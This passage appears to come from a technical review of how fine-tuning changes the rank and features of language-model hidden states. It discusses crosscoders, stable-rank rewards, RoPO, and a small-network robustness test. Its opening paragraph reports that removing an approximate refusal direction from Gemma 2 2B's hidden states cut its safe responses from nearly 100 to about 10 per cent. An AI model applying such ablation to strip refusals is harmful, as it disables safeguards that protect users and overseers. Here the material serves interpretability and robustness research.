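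They tested this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. The match was loose, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, but removing the approximation from the hidden states still cut the share of safe responses from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. Features chosen from the base model's activations lowered it only to about 70 per cent, and only 5 of the 64 features were in both sets.

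This is good evidence that the chat models gained few new features, but weak evidence that they kept the old ones. If tuning had deleted a third of the base model's features, the chat states would consist of the remaining two thirds, and the base dictionary would still reconstruct them well. Detecting a loss requires the reverse test, reconstructing the base model's states with a dictionary trained on the chat model. The strongest directions also dominate unexplained variance, so this measure could miss the loss of weaker directions that the model needs.

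A crosscoder could in principle reveal lost features, because it learns one dictionary for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the chat model has zero length, tuning may have deleted that feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that such zeros can be misleading. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, focusing on features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 of these, but most were also present in the base model. Training penalises the length of both directions, so a feature that contributes little to one model can end up with zero length there.

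A different training rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely fixed this. Adding the crosscoder's estimate of the difference between the models to the base model's states closed 59 per cent of the gap in next-token predictions over whole responses, and 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start. Many of the remaining chat-only features responded mainly to chat-template markers.

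Shared features tended to have longer directions in the chat model, which suggests rescaling. But if all the directions grew by the same factor, effective rank would not change. Minder and colleagues largely did not explore the features found only in the base model, which are the ones that matter most for whether information was lost. They also caution that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

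### Rewarding answers with a higher stable rank

These comparisons cannot show that a change in rank causes a change in behaviour. To test this, researchers have to alter the rank deliberately. Tang and Yang (2025) came close to this in *SR-GRPO* by using stable rank as a reward. For each prompt, the model in training writes eight answers. A frozen copy of the original model processes each answer, and the reward is the stable rank of the resulting matrix of last-layer token states. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards, without human preferences or answer checking.

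The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. "Perplexity" here means a reward for text that the model considers probable.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.0 | 58.5 |
| Stable rank | 32.4 | 64.7 |
| Perplexity | 29.1 | 63.8 |
| Model grades its own answers | 30.0 | 61.6 |
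| Learned reward model | 27.3 | 62.7 |

Stable rank gave the best averages, but the margins are small. More than half of Qwen's gain comes from AIME, a 30-problem competition on which the model solved four problems instead of one. On the DeepSeek model, the perplexity reward gained 5.3 points, compared with 6.2 for stable rank.

The experiment also provides almost no evidence about rank collapse as defined here, because each matrix contains the tokens of one answer, not states from many texts. A model that gave the same varied, well-written answer to every prompt could receive a high reward while its states across prompts became nearly identical. Tang and Yang compute the reward from a frozen copy so that the model can't raise it by altering its own internal geometry. Training therefore changes which answers the model writes without directly rewarding any change in its hidden states.

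The results also do not support a general rule that higher rank is better. In pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, the preferred answer had the higher stable rank 84 per cent of the time, as measured with Qwen3-8B. It had the higher entropy rank, computed from singular values, in only 54.5 per cent of pairs, and in only 13 per cent of the mathematics pairs. Length may partly explain the difference, since longer answers can reach a higher entropy rank but tended to have a lower stable rank. The stable-rank reward may therefore work mainly by discouraging long, repetitive answers.

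### Rotating weights during preference tuning

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, blame redundancy for the forgetting and long-winded answers that DPO can cause. Their method, RoPO, is supposed to prevent it by constraining the hidden states. However, they measured redundancy in the weights. Treating the columns $w_i$ of a weight matrix as vectors scaled to length 1, they computed

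$$\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert},$$

which grows as the vectors crowd together. In the attention weights they examined in the first two layers, this number fell during SFT and rose during DPO. It rose more when the penalty for departing from the reference model was weaker.

RoPO runs DPO but can change the affected weight matrices only by rotating all the vectors of a matrix together, which preserves the angles between them, and by changing the vectors' lengths. The rank of the hidden states can still change. Suppose a layer's two inputs have variances of 100 and 1. One weight vector multiplies the first input by 0.1, and the other multiplies the second by 1. Both outputs then have a variance of 1, and the participation ratio is 2. Rotating both weight vectors by 90 degrees applies the larger weight to the input with the larger variance. The output variances become 100 and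 0.01, and the participation ratio falls to almost 1, even though the angle between the weight vectors is the same.

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions before tuning it on instructions and preferences.

| Method | Old questions, average accuracy | New task, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction and preference tuning | 85.0 | 3.4 |
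| RoPO | 85.4 | 13.7 |
| DPO | 83.8 | 11.6 |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0 | 9.4 |
| IPO (a variant of DPO) | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| SimPO | 70.5 | 12.7 |

RoPO has the best combination of scores, so it may well be useful. But ordinary DPO caused very little forgetting, and DPO with LoRA caused none on average, even though it doesn't preserve angles. RoPO also trains only 0.015 per cent as many parameters as full tuning, which could limit forgetting by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that redundancy causes forgetting, let alone that low rank in the hidden states does.

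### Mild and strong pressure in a small network

Nakamura optimized rank more directly, in a network with 128 hidden units. The network first learned a simple yes-or-no task and was then trained to follow a "safety" rule of answering 0 whenever three of its inputs all exceeded 1. An extra term in the loss rewarded a high stable rank in the matrix of changes to the hidden states, rather than in the activations themselves. To test robustness, Nakamura deleted the strongest directions of these changes from the hidden states and measured how often the network still obeyed the rule.

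| Strength of pressure | Rank ratio | Obeys, nothing deleted | 40 directions deleted | 80 directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 96% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.40 | 78% | 100% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.41 | 71% | 10% | 14% |

Mild pressure made the rule much more robust with few drawbacks. Strong pressure weakened the rule and made it fragile again, even though the rank ratio, the measure applied earlier to safety tuning in large models, stayed at about 0.40. Two networks with the same rank can therefore behave very differently under damage. Nakamura concludes that rank is useful as a diagnostic but not as a training target.

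The robustness itself is less certain. With a pressure of 5, the network followed the rule more often after losing 80 of its 128 dimensions than before. Since the safe answer is always 0, a damaged network that answered 0 to everything would follow the rule every time. Accuracy on the original task after each deletion would show whether this happened, but the results don't include it.

### Changing the rank and nothing else

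Each of these interventions changes more than rank. Stable-rank rewards change the style of the answers, RoPO restricts which weight changes are possible, and Nakamura's extra term competes with the training goal. The penalties that Liu and colleagues tried against narrowing have the same problem. A benefit from any of these methods therefore doesn't show that higher rank caused it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the treated model with a control whose training is equally constrained but whose rank is left alone, and showing that effective rank across texts rose only in the treated model.

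One part of a transformer permits a cleaner experiment. In an attention head, a value matrix $W_V$ turns each token's state into a shorter vector, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the weighted average of those vectors into the head's output. No nonlinear step acts on the vectors in between, so for any invertible matrix A,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O A^{-1})(A W_V).$$

Replacing the two matrices with the bracketed versions can stretch or flatten the spectrum of the intermediate vectors at will. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding, so any loss of capability would have to appear later, such as when the model learns a new task or someone stores its weights with fewer bits. A researcher could make several versions of one model that differ only in this way, fine-tune them on the same data and compare how quickly they learn. An equally exact test isn't possible in the residual stream, because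 stretching the vectors there would change the result of layer normalisation.
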